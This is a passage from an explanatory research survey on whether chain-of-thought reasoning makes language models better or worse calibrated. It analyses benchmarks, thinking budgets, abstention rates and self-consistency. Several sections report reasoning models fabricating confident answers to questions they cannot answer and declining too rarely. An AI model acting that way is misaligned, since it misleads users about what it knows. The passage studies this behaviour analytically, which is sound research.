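| SimpleQA | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 | 0.515 | 0.324 |
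| FreshQA | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.442 | 0.356 | 0.299 |

On the first three benchmarks, reasoning training greatly improved calibration. But much of the improvement on AIME came from solving more problems, since the reasoning models were about as confident as the ordinary ones. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By this calculation, mean confidence was about 85% for Qwen2.5-32B and about 90% for R1-Distill, while accuracy rose from 10% to 66%. Mean confidence was about 80% for DeepSeek-V3 and 82% for DeepSeek-R1, while accuracy rose from 23% to 68%.

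The reasoning models' confidence was more informative. AUROC on AIME was 0.695 for Qwen2.5-32B, 0.813 for R1-Distill and 0.928 for Skywork. Uniformly high confidence could not produce this increase. Skywork solved fewer AIME problems than R1-Distill (51%) but had a lower ECE, so its confidence must have been lower, at about 70%.

The extra gain from reinforcement learning is surprising, because rewarding right answers does not directly reward calibration. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this training encourages reflection. They note that DeepCoder, a smaller model trained on programming, and Skywork, trained on mathematics, both improved outside the subjects they were trained on. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only three models trained this way, one of which is not a direct continuation of its ordinary counterpart.

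On the factual benchmarks, the distilled models were worse calibrated than the ordinary ones, and reinforcement learning only brought Skywork back to about the level of Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, was the exception and improved on both benchmarks.

The reasoning models also tried to answer nearly every question. Over the two benchmarks, Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 questions, while R1-Distill declined 76 and Skywork 63. DeepSeek-V3 declined 480 and DeepSeek-R1 declined 81. On the questions that Qwen2.5-32B declined and Skywork answered, Skywork was right 3% of the time, with a mean confidence of roughly 68%. DeepSeek-R1 did better on the questions that only it answered, getting 11% right with a mean confidence of about 48%.

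These extra attempts affect the comparison because Zeng and colleagues computed ECE only for questions that a model attempted. On questions that all three 32-billion-parameter models attempted, ECE was 0.591 for the ordinary model, 0.640 for the distilled one and 0.600 for Skywork. The distilled model was still worse calibrated on these questions, though the gap was smaller than in the overall figures.

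Zeng and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues tested some of the same models, including R1-Distill-32B against Qwen2.5-32B, but reached different conclusions about factual questions. One likely reason is the difficulty of the questions. R1-Distill got 73% of TriviaQA questions right but only 7% of SimpleQA questions, and a chain of thought can bring up useful alternatives only if the model knows something about the subject. Another likely reason is the confidence scale. Zeng and colleagues asked for a number, and when Yoon and colleagues did the same, the reasoning models' advantage in ECE on NonambigQA also mostly disappeared.

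Asking for confidence in a separate second turn did not consistently improve calibration. On SimpleQA it lowered Qwen2.5-32B's ECE from 0.623 to 0.506 but raised R1-Distill's from 0.702 to 0.725 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.324 to 0.551. On FreshQA, which includes questions with false premises, it helped most of the models. The models' confidence did reflect difficulty to some extent, at least on science questions, where they were both less confident and less accurate after longer reasoning chains.

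### Models of 2026

In newer, much more capable reasoning models tested in 2026, Kumaran found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the answer-token probability did in four of seven combinations of model and benchmark. In models that answered without reasoning, it had always done worse. This may be partly because the token probability is less useful when a model's uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning. Stated confidence in the reasoning models still followed how readily the models committed to an answer more closely than it followed correctness.

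*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* finds a gap between how decisively models write and their internal confidence. Distillation changed the internal confidence of the models tested but didn't necessarily change how decisively they wrote.

Most other recent comparisons count how often a model abstains, that is, declines to answer. Abstention is related to confidence but also depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing. A model that is right with probability p should answer when

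$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If wrong answers carry no penalty, as is usual in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it should always answer. A perfectly calibrated model might therefore never abstain. Thinking can also justify abstaining less, for example when it raises the chance of being right from 40% to 60%.

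*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that rewards for final answers teach models to commit to an answer when they should admit failure. It cites a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues in which reasoning training made models an average of 24% worse at abstaining across two pairs of models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for questions that lack necessary information. Compared with their ordinary versions, the reasoning models were much worse at abstaining than at answering, and they wrote long chains of reasoning for questions they should have declined.

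In other tests, the effect depended on the model. In *HalluHard* (2026), GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with thinking than without, especially on obscure knowledge, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested models on questions about videos, including some that could not be answered from the footage. Thinking raised the share of unanswerable questions that one model declined by 4 to 13 points, but lowered it in another comparison. When the models failed to abstain, they nearly always described something that was not in the video, and thinking more about an invented observation won't help much.

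In a ranking from the University of Hong Kong, thinking versions scored higher for avoiding factual errors: 73 against 64 for Claude 4 Opus, 72 against 68 for GPT-5 and 60 against 57 for ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro. The GPT-5 comparison is less clean because the alternative was its automatic mode, which can also decide to think. The thinking versions of Claude and Doubao scored 4 points lower for staying faithful to the instructions or source material.

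If reasoning models abstain too little, the cause may be their training more than the length of their reasoning. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark built around things that don't exist, found that reasoning models fabricated more answers than ordinary ones. But GPT-OSS-20B fabricated fewer answers at medium effort than at low effort.

The leading models of late 2026 also differ widely in how readily they abstain, even at high effort settings. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual knowledge with a score equal to the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort got 68% of the questions right and scored 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 with fewer right answers. Of the questions it didn't get right, it answered only 11% wrongly and mostly declined the rest, while Claude answered roughly 70%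 of such questions wrongly. These figures imply that Gemini was right on about 59% of all questions and wrong on about 5%.

However, a model can have a low rate of wrong answers among the questions it fails and still not be useful. In an earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model running without reasoning, had the lowest rate (1%), presumably because it declined almost everything it didn't know.

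How often a reasoning model abstains can also change between releases. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstained less than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

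## Does a larger thinking budget make a model overconfident?

Reasoning models and ordinary models differ in more than how long they think, so a more controlled test keeps the model fixed and varies only its thinking budget. Three papers that do this conclude that more thinking makes models overconfident. That seems to contradict Yoon and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues, who found that thinking improves calibration on most reasoning problems.

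A larger budget changes the overconfidence gap by

$$\Delta\text{gap} = \Delta\text{mean confidence} - \Delta\text{accuracy}$$

To show that thinking makes a model overconfident, a study has to measure the changes in both confidence and accuracy on the same questions. If a model's confidence rises by 5 points and its accuracy by 10, it is surer of its answers but 5 points less overconfident. If its accuracy stays the same, the same rise in confidence makes it 5 points more overconfident.

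### More confidence in answers that stay wrong

Mei and colleagues tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high effort on five datasets. ARC-Challenge and MMLU are older sets of exam-style questions that are easy for reasoning models. StrategyQA and GPQA are harder, and SimpleQA contains questions about obscure facts. According to the paper's abstract, reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". The most specific evidence for this is that ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude between low and high effort.

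These figures cover only the questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on those questions is zero in every bin, so the formula for ECE reduces to

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|0 - \text{conf}(b)\bigr| = \text{mean confidence}$$

o3-mini became 7 points more confident in answers that stayed wrong, and Claude became 2 points more confident. Similarly, people grow surer of their answers to syllogisms without getting more of them right. But the selection leaves out every question that extra thinking fixed, so it can't show whether calibration got worse overall.

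Even a perfectly calibrated model could produce the same result. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right at low effort and gives 60% confidence on all of them. At high effort it gets 70% right and gives 70% confidence. Its ECE is zero both times. But on the questions it gets wrong at both levels, its ECE rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

Mei and colleagues found that deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration on average over all questions. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. If the models were overconfident at every level of confidence, these figures imply that their mean confidence rose by about 5 points, half as much as their accuracy. On easier datasets, including StrategyQA, little changed.

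SimpleQA was the exception. Accuracy rose slightly with effort, but ECE rose much more, so the models became more overconfident overall. This agrees with what Zeng and colleagues found for obscure facts.

Mei and colleagues also pooled the answers from all five datasets. At higher effort, more answers had confidence between 85% and 100%, and accuracy fell among those with confidence of 90–95%. SimpleQA may account for much of this, since every model scored below 40% on it. At higher effort, the models more often failed to give a usable answer, especially on science questions, so the results for the three effort levels don't cover exactly the same questions.

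### Asking for criticism instead of more thinking

In another experiment, Mei and colleagues had one instance of a model answer a question and state its confidence. A fresh instance then read the question, the chain of thought and the answer, criticised the reasoning, and gave its own confidence that the answer was right. The second instance couldn't change the answer, so any change in ECE had to come from the difference in confidence.

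The researchers tried three instructions for the second instance, from mildest to strictest: to think about the chain, to identify its flaws, and to identify its flaws without seeing the first instance's confidence. One example question asked when Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra. The first instance answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the right answer is 1969. The second pointed out that the chain relied on guesses from the artists' biographies, and lowered the confidence to 20%.

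Averaged over three models and the three harder datasets, the mild instruction slightly raised ECE, while both requests to find flaws lowered it, most on SimpleQA. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found a similar effect when people wrote reasons against their own answers.

Another explanation is that telling a model to find flaws implies that there are some, which may lower its confidence in right and wrong answers alike. That alone would improve the ECE of an overconfident model. It would also explain why the strictest instruction made ECE slightly worse on StrategyQA, where models get most answers right. AUROC could show whether criticism helps models tell right answers from wrong ones, but Mei and colleagues report only calibration errors.

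Criticism improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident, nearly doubling the share of its answers with 90–95% confidence. Claude was the best calibrated of the models at the start, which left it the least room to improve but doesn't explain why its confidence rose. Mei and colleagues suggest that the cause may be details of Claude that Anthropic doesn't publish.

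### Guessing how confident scientists are

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) conclude in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* that larger budgets consistently make calibration worse, but they use "calibration" in a different sense. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many statements in its reports with a level of confidence, from low to very high, based on the evidence and how far experts agree. The researchers removed the labels from 300 statements and had models guess what they were. They did the same with the International Agency for Research on Cancer's (IARC) ratings of how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer.

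A model that answers "low confidence" here is guessing the scientists' view, and it may have high confidence in that guess. The models never rated their confidence in their own guesses. The experiment therefore measures how accurate the guesses are and whether they tend to be too high or too low, but not whether the models' confidence matches how often they are right.

The researchers varied the thinking budget of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0 to 24,576 tokens:

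| Thinking budget | Accuracy on IPCC statements |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| 64–192 tokens (best result) | 45.0% |
| 768 tokens (worst result) | 35.7% |
| 24,576 tokens | 41.7% |

The model did as well with the largest budget as with none, so accuracy doesn't simply fall as thinking gets longer. With 300 statements, each figure has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, and picking the best and worst of many budgets exaggerates the difference. On the IARC ratings, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model could think, and it was 62.2% at the largest budget. Thinking didn't help with this task, and it may have hurt a little.

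Thinking also made the model overstate the scientists' confidence. Its average guess on the IPCC statements was 6% too high without thinking and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. On the IARC ratings, the figure rose from 15.6% without thinking to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens. A model that overstates how certain scientists are may also overstate its own certainty, but the experiment doesn't test this.

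Lacombe and colleagues also found that giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a search engine raised its accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. They take this as a sign that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the researchers collected the confidence labels from IPCC reports, which print them in brackets at the end of each statement, so a model that finds the original sentence can copy the answer. The result therefore gives little reason to think that search improves a model's confidence on questions whose answers it can't look up.

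### A small study with figures that conflict

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, predicted that calibration would improve with a little thinking and then get worse as the model committed to its first idea. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small chat model without reasoning training, on 47 trick questions. In one, a frog climbs 3 metres up a 10-metre wall each day and slips back 2 metres each night. It reaches the top on day 8, but a common wrong answer is day 10.

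They varied the amount of thinking only by rewording the prompt, aiming for about 0, 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens. The table gives their results, with mean confidence calculated from the accuracy and the gap.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap (points) | Mean confidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 46.1% | 49.3 | 95.4% | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences first | 73.2% | 24.9 | 98.1% | 0.104 |
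| Step by step | 65.3% | 33.6 | 98.9% | 0.050 |
| Try several approaches and check | 73.9% | 24.5 | 98.4% | 0.015 |

The reported ECE is worst after a little thinking and best after the most thinking, which is nearly the opposite of the prediction. But these ECE values can't be right, because ECE is never smaller than the overconfidence gap:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\bigl|\text{conf}(b)-\text{acc}(b)\bigr| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(b)-\text{acc}(b)\bigr)\Bigr| = |\text{gap}|$$

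If the gap for direct answers was 49.3 points, the ECE was at least 0.493, more than ten times the reported value. Averaging over repeated runs, as the researchers did, doesn't change this.

If the gaps are correct, overconfidence halved between no thinking and the most thinking, which is the reverse of what the study's title suggests. It fell because accuracy rose by 28 points while confidence was already near its ceiling. The setback at the step-by-step instruction could easily be chance. With about 40 to 50 usable responses per instruction, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 7 points.

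Missing results weaken the study further. Only 574 of 1,368 responses contained both a scorable answer and a scorable confidence. As Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge, an unsure model may be more likely to hedge than to give a number, so the scored responses would overrepresent cases where its confidence was high. They also ran a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, but only without thinking.

### Hard questions produce long traces

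Some analyses compare the long traces a model wrote with its short ones, instead of changing the budget. These are easy to misread, because models write more when a question is hard, and they are also more often wrong on hard questions. An invented example shows how far this can mislead:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Length of trace | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| Accuracy without thinking → with | 90% → 95% | 20% → 50% |
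| Confidence without thinking → with | 95% → 97% | 75% → 80% |
| Overconfidence gap (points) | 5 → 2 | 55 → 30 |

Thinking reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy on questions with both short and long traces, and the reduction was larger on those with long traces. After thinking, the gap was still 30 points on the long-trace questions and 2 points on the short-trace ones, so someone who looked only at the finished traces could wrongly conclude that long thinking causes overconfidence.

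The same reversal appears in real data. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked models to forecast 1,000 quantities, such as the size of the year's shortfall in silver supply. For each one, the model gave a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability. Coverage is the share of ranges that do contain the true value, and coverage below 90% means overconfidence. When models could search a news archive without limit, coverage was about 86% on questions where they searched once and 65% where they searched five times. The researchers attribute this to difficulty, since models search more when a question is harder to answer.

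When Qin and Andriushchenko instead set the effort level themselves and gave models fixed background information, coverage mostly rose:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |

The first three models also improved on a score that penalises wide ranges, so they didn't gain coverage just by widening every range. All four were still overconfident at every level. Only the gain for Claude Opus 4.5 is large compared with the margin of error, which is nearly 3 points for each figure.

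Output length relates to errors differently across models. *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 in its standard mode wrote a median of 58 tokens when it was wrong and 40 when it was right. GPT-5.1's wrong answers had a lower median length than its right ones but a higher mean, because a few were very long.

Comparing several traces for the same question controls for question difficulty, but one trace may still be longer because the model ran into a problem that it avoided in another. Researchers have to control the length themselves to measure its effect.

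### Effort levels, token limits and "Wait"

A thinking budget can be set as an effort level, which lets the model think briefly about easy questions and at length about hard ones, or as a token limit, which affects only the chains of thought that would otherwise exceed it. If a model usually stops after 3,000 tokens, raising its limit from 8,000 to 16,000 will change almost nothing.

*Is That Your Final Answer?* (2025) makes a model think for a set length, even when it would otherwise stop sooner. If the model produces the marker that ends its thinking before reaching that length, the software replaces the marker with the word "Wait". Once the thinking reaches the set length, the software ends it and the model answers.

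Adding "Wait" until every chain reaches the same length gives the easiest questions the most unnecessary thinking. In a chain of thought, "Wait" often comes just before the model finds a mistake, so adding it may suggest that the current answer is wrong. The model must also continue past the point where it would normally have stopped, which its training may not have prepared it to do.

Forcing a model to keep thinking when it would have stopped, for example by adding "Wait", can correct little if most of its answers are already right. A model that gets 90% right on its own gains accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At a higher effort level, the model can still stop early on questions it has already solved. Yoon and colleagues found that adding "Wait" didn't reliably improve calibration, but this is weak evidence about how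 a higher effort setting would affect it.

### Effort levels in newer models

Other recent tests that change the effort level of one model find small gains or no effect. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions at three effort levels, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, arithmetic, exact words from well-known texts, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, and was 0.121 at high effort. Some of the improvement may come from more right answers.

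Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found no significant benefit from more reasoning effort. They asked nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models gave ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. At higher effort, the ranges were wider but didn't contain the true value significantly more often. Two models without reasoning were about as overconfident, so thinking doesn't seem to be the source of the problem.

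In their results, the effort level also affected which questions a model answered. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no valid answer 89% of the time because it used up the budget before it could reply. With 16,000 tokens, it always answered. Gemini 3 Pro gave no valid answer to 21.5% of questions at low effort and answered them all at high effort, but its median error rose from 16% to 21%. Hobor and colleagues explain that the questions it answered at low effort tended to be easier, so the higher error may not mean that extra thinking made it less accurate.

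Readers often have to check whether a paper varied the effort level at all. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) lists as a key finding that enhanced reasoning hurts calibration. The evidence is that GPT-5.2 at its highest effort had an ECE of 0.395 on 300 questions from a prediction market, compared with 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5. The two models come from different companies, and Nel didn't test either of them at a second effort level.

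The ECE of GPT-5.2 is probably also too high. The prompt asked for the probability of a "yes" outcome, but GPT-5.2 seems to have stated its confidence in whichever answer it chose, because it gave a figure below 50% only once, although 60% of the outcomes were "no". The accuracies that Nel lists for it by confidence level also average 40%, the share of "yes" outcomes, while its actual accuracy was 65%. Its mean confidence was 80%, so it was overconfident by about 15 points. That is still more than Claude's 4.5 points, but far less than the 40 points that the listed accuracies imply.

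### Does this contradict the benefit of thinking?

A larger thinking budget mostly doesn't make a model overconfident. Yoon and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues compared long chains of thought with short ones or none, whereas Mei and colleagues compared long chains with longer ones. The first stretch of thinking can bring most of the improvement in calibration, and GPT-5's scores at its three effort levels fit this pattern. None of the three papers that attribute harm to larger budgets gives sound evidence that they worsen overall calibration on reasoning problems. Mei and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues agree that thinking can harm calibration on questions about obscure facts.

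The best evidence of harm on reasoning problems comes from *Beyond Calibration* (2026), which used a different design. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated their confidence before and after solving each problem. The second judgment was often better. But after solving logic problems, Claude was more overconfident (ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472) and worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695). Both judgments concern the same answers, so a change in accuracy can't explain the decline. The experiment doesn't show whether a smaller budget would have avoided it.

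The way researchers measure confidence can also reverse the result. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Reasoning worsened the calibration of their answer-token probabilities in most cases, in one case raising ECE from 0.047 to 0.200. But when the researchers measured confidence by agreement between repeated answers, reasoning improved calibration in all 16 model-dataset pairs they could compare.

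## Why does one chain of thought overstate confidence, and do several correct it?

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, reasoning mostly worsened the calibration of answer-token probabilities but improved the calibration of agreement between repeated answers. Both effects follow from the way a chain of thought changes the model's probabilities. A model can write many different chains for one question. Its overall probability of giving answer y to question x is an average over all of them, counting each chain z in proportion to how likely the model is to write it:

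$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z)$$

A single chain z gives a researcher only P(y | x, z), which is usually close to 1 for the answer that the chain implies. This value is accurate as a prediction of the next words and overconfident only when used as an estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

Suppose a model writes ten traces for a question with two options. Six end in A and four in B, and each gives its own answer a probability of 0.99. Someone who sees only one trace sees 99% confidence in A or B, depending on which trace it is. Averaging the probability of A over all ten gives (6 × 0.99 + 4 × 0.01)/10 = 0.598, close to the 0.6 share of traces that end in A. Averaging the probability that each trace gives to its own answer would still produce 0.99.

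But a model can be consistently wrong, so comparing traces reveals an error only if some of them avoid it. If every trace relies on the same false fact, all ten reach the same wrong answer and agreement is 1.0.

If the errors are independent, however, 0.6 is too low. Suppose A and B are equally likely at the outset and each trace has an independent 60% chance of being right. A vote of six to four then favours A by (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25 to 1, so A is right 69% of the time. On a deceptive question of the kind Koriat describes, where each trace has only a 40% chance of being right, the same vote is right 31% of the time. In this example, agreement of 0.6 is calibrated if 24% of the questions are deceptive, overconfident if more are, and underconfident if fewer are.

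### Confidence rises for right and wrong answers alike

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith) tests four open models that accept both images and text: Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B, and Qwen3-VL with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each model answered four sets of questions, once directly and once after being told to think step by step. OK-VQA asks about images but requires outside knowledge, MathVista covers visual mathematics problems, and MMMU-Pro-Vision covers expert-level questions. Oxford-IIIT Pet, which asks for the breed of a cat or dog, was included because reasoning should help little there. The paper also tests a version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for reasoning.

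Their main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, depends only on how answers rank by confidence, as AUROC does. It measures how quickly the error rate falls as one discards answers from least to most confident. A random order scores 0 and a perfect order scores 1. The table gives results for the smaller Qwen model, both answering directly and told to reason, and for the version trained to reason.

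| Questions | Answer-token probability | Agreement among ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.710 → 0.231 → 0.120 | 0.525 → 0.264 → 0.223 |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 → 0.241 → 0.110 | 0.436 → 0.478 → 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.450 → 0.123 → 0.357 | 0.107 → 0.434 → 0.455 |
| MathVista | 0.432 → 0.219 → 0.011 | 0.345 → 0.684 → 0.767 |

On MathVista, the reasoning-trained model answered 80% of questions correctly, compared with 64% for direct answers, but its answer-token probability was almost useless for telling which answers were right. Instructing models to reason lowered this measure's score in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. The score for agreement improved in 12 combinations and got worse in the other four, all of them on pet breeds. Results were mixed for self-reported confidence, the probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether its answer is correct.

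Welch and colleagues recommend agreement among sampled answers as the confidence measure for models that reason. Agreement is clearly better than the answer-token probability after a chain of thought. Its advantage over the answer-token probability of a first answer is much less clear, and the first answer needs only one short reply instead of ten long ones. The first answer's token probability ranked right answers above wrong ones better than agreement after reasoning did in 13 of the 16 combinations by the rejection ratio, and in nine by rank correlation. Agreement after reasoning had the lower ECE in eight. Its main advantage is that it applies to deliberated answers, which were mostly more accurate on MathVista and MMMU-Pro-Vision.

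Agreement also remained poorly calibrated on the hardest questions. When the smaller Qwen model reasoned about MMMU-Pro-Vision, the majority answer was right 48% of the time and agreement had an ECE of 0.336. If all of that error is overconfidence, about 82% of the ten answers matched on average, so many of the traces must have made the same mistake.

Further tests support the idea that the model's own text raises its confidence. Confidence was lower after longer traces, so length alone can't be the cause. Confidence was higher when the trace mentioned the final answer more often, even among wrong answers. As traces from the smaller Qwen model progressed, the probability of the final answer rose at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong.

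In the most direct test, the researchers masked every exact occurrence of the model's final answer in the trace and recomputed the probability of that answer. Accuracy could not change, because the answer stayed the same. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens.

| Rejection ratio of the answer-token probability | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.498 | 0.522 |
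| After the full trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Answer masked in the trace | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

Masking the answer reversed 94% of the loss caused by reasoning on OK-VQA, but only about a fifth of it on MathVista. A mathematical trace can imply its result without stating it, as "12 divided by 4" implies 3. Masking may also break a calculation, which would explain why random masking did so much harm on MathVista. The experiment therefore shows that explicit mentions of the answer matter on short factual questions, but it is weaker evidence for mathematics.

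In a small additional experiment, the model answered 200 MathVista questions, then reasoned and answered again with its earlier text still in context. From the second round on, it assigned its answer a probability close to 1. A model gets no independent evidence from rereading its own argument.

### Commitment before the trace

In the ten-trace example, the model settles on an answer while it writes, but a model may also settle on one before it writes anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for this in five ordinary chat models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from a few premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports is plausible.

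The researchers recorded each model's internal activations at the last token before the chain of thought. On 500 training questions, they subtracted the average activation before a "no" answer from the average before a "yes". They used this difference as a probe to predict the model's final answer, correct or not, on 500 other questions. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.988 for anachronisms and social questions, 0.81 to 0.96 for sports, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. The chain of thought also generally raised accuracy most on logical deduction, so the models probably worked out more of the answer in the chain on that task.

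Cox and colleagues tested whether answers depended on the chain of thought by replacing it with an ellipsis in 50 correctly answered questions for each model and task. In 18 of the 20 model-task combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B on sports, where 52% changed. The test may understate how often the chain matters on harder questions, because it used only questions the models had answered correctly.

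A model can reach an answer before it writes its reasoning and still change that answer when given a misleading argument. Removing the chain of thought changed only 2% to 14% of the models' answers about anachronisms, but replacing it with a similar chain that implied the opposite answer changed 52% to 78%.

Cox and colleagues also added the probe's direction to the model's activations while it was writing, to push it toward the answer it had not given. This often flipped the answer, and more often than an equally large push in a random direction did. Some of the resulting chains contained invented facts. One supported a false conclusion by calling the footballer Lionel Messi a basketball player. Others stated the facts correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. In one of these, the model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest"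 implausible.

This shows that the direction affects the answer, but not exactly when it does so. The researchers kept pushing the model along that direction while it wrote its final answer, so some answers may have flipped because the push directly affected those last words.

The results were different for GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested. The probe was much worse at predicting its answers, except on anachronisms, where the AUROC was still above 0.9. Steering flipped hardly any more answers than random pushes did, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models decide more within the chain because reinforcement learning rewards chains that lead to right answers. Results from one model and one steering method aren't enough to establish this, and at least one forecasting model has most of its answers set before it starts reasoning.

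Whether several traces can correct overconfidence depends on when the model commits to an answer. If it commits while writing, different traces can reach different answers, and their disagreement reveals uncertainty that a single trace doesn't show. If it commits beforehand, every trace starts with the same leaning. The traces will then mostly give the same answer, though their reasons may differ, and agreement will be high whether that answer is right or wrong.

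### One model as an inner crowd

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, in which a model writes several chains of thought and takes the most common final answer. The method raised accuracy on reasoning problems and became a standard technique. It can remove errors that occur in a minority of chains, but errors shared across chains limit its accuracy no matter how many the model writes.

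*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives this limit for votes among different models, and the same mathematics applies to repeated answers from one model. Suppose every voter is wrong with probability e, and whether a voter is wrong depends partly on a normally distributed factor that all voters share and partly on noise of its own. If ρ is the correlation that the shared factor creates, the error rate of an unlimited vote is

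$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(e)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters who are each wrong 30% of the time, the vote is still wrong 12% of the time at ρ = 0.2 and 28% of the time at ρ = 0.8.

For numerical estimates, the closest counterpart to the human inner-crowd experiments is a study by Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The 529 questions asked for quantities that one can only estimate, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten and split the error of answer k to question j into three parts:

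$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}$$

Here μ is the model's overall bias, c_j is the additional error shared by all its answers to question j, and u_jk is the error that varies from one answer to the next. Averaging the model's answers to a question reduces only u_jk.

For the median model, the common part c_j made up 90.6% of the variance in errors. The average of 30 answers had an error only 1.7% smaller than a single answer, and the largest reduction for any model was 5.4%. If the answers to each question had scattered around the truth, averaging 30 of them would have cut the error by 74% to 79%. With a correlation of 0.906, the value of 30 answers in terms of mean squared error is equivalent to

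$$\frac{30}{1 + 29 \times 0.906} = 1.10$$

answers with uncorrelated errors. In the Dutch casino, one person's ten guesses were worth 1.6 to 2.0 first guesses from different people. The comparison is loose, because the casino figures describe many people answering one question and the model figures describe errors over many questions. But these models seem to gain much less from repetition than people do.

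The repeated answers to each question varied independently around the wrong value. After the researchers subtracted the average error on each question, the remaining errors were essentially uncorrelated.

This also explains why making a model's answers more random did little to improve their average. When four models answered again at a higher sampling temperature, which makes less probable words more likely, the spread of their answers more than quadrupled, but the error of the average changed by about 1% at most. People who guess again after three weeks may remember different facts, whereas a model draws every answer from the same weights and the same question.

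Asking models to reconsider helped about as little. When the 15 models revised their answers twice, seeing only their own previous answer each time, their average error fell by 0.029 powers of ten. When they could also see the answers of other copies of the same model, the gain was no larger, although the copies agreed much more. In the main experiment, three rounds of such discussion removed 93% of the disagreement within a team of five but barely changed the error its members shared. Agreement after discussion would therefore be a poor measure of confidence.

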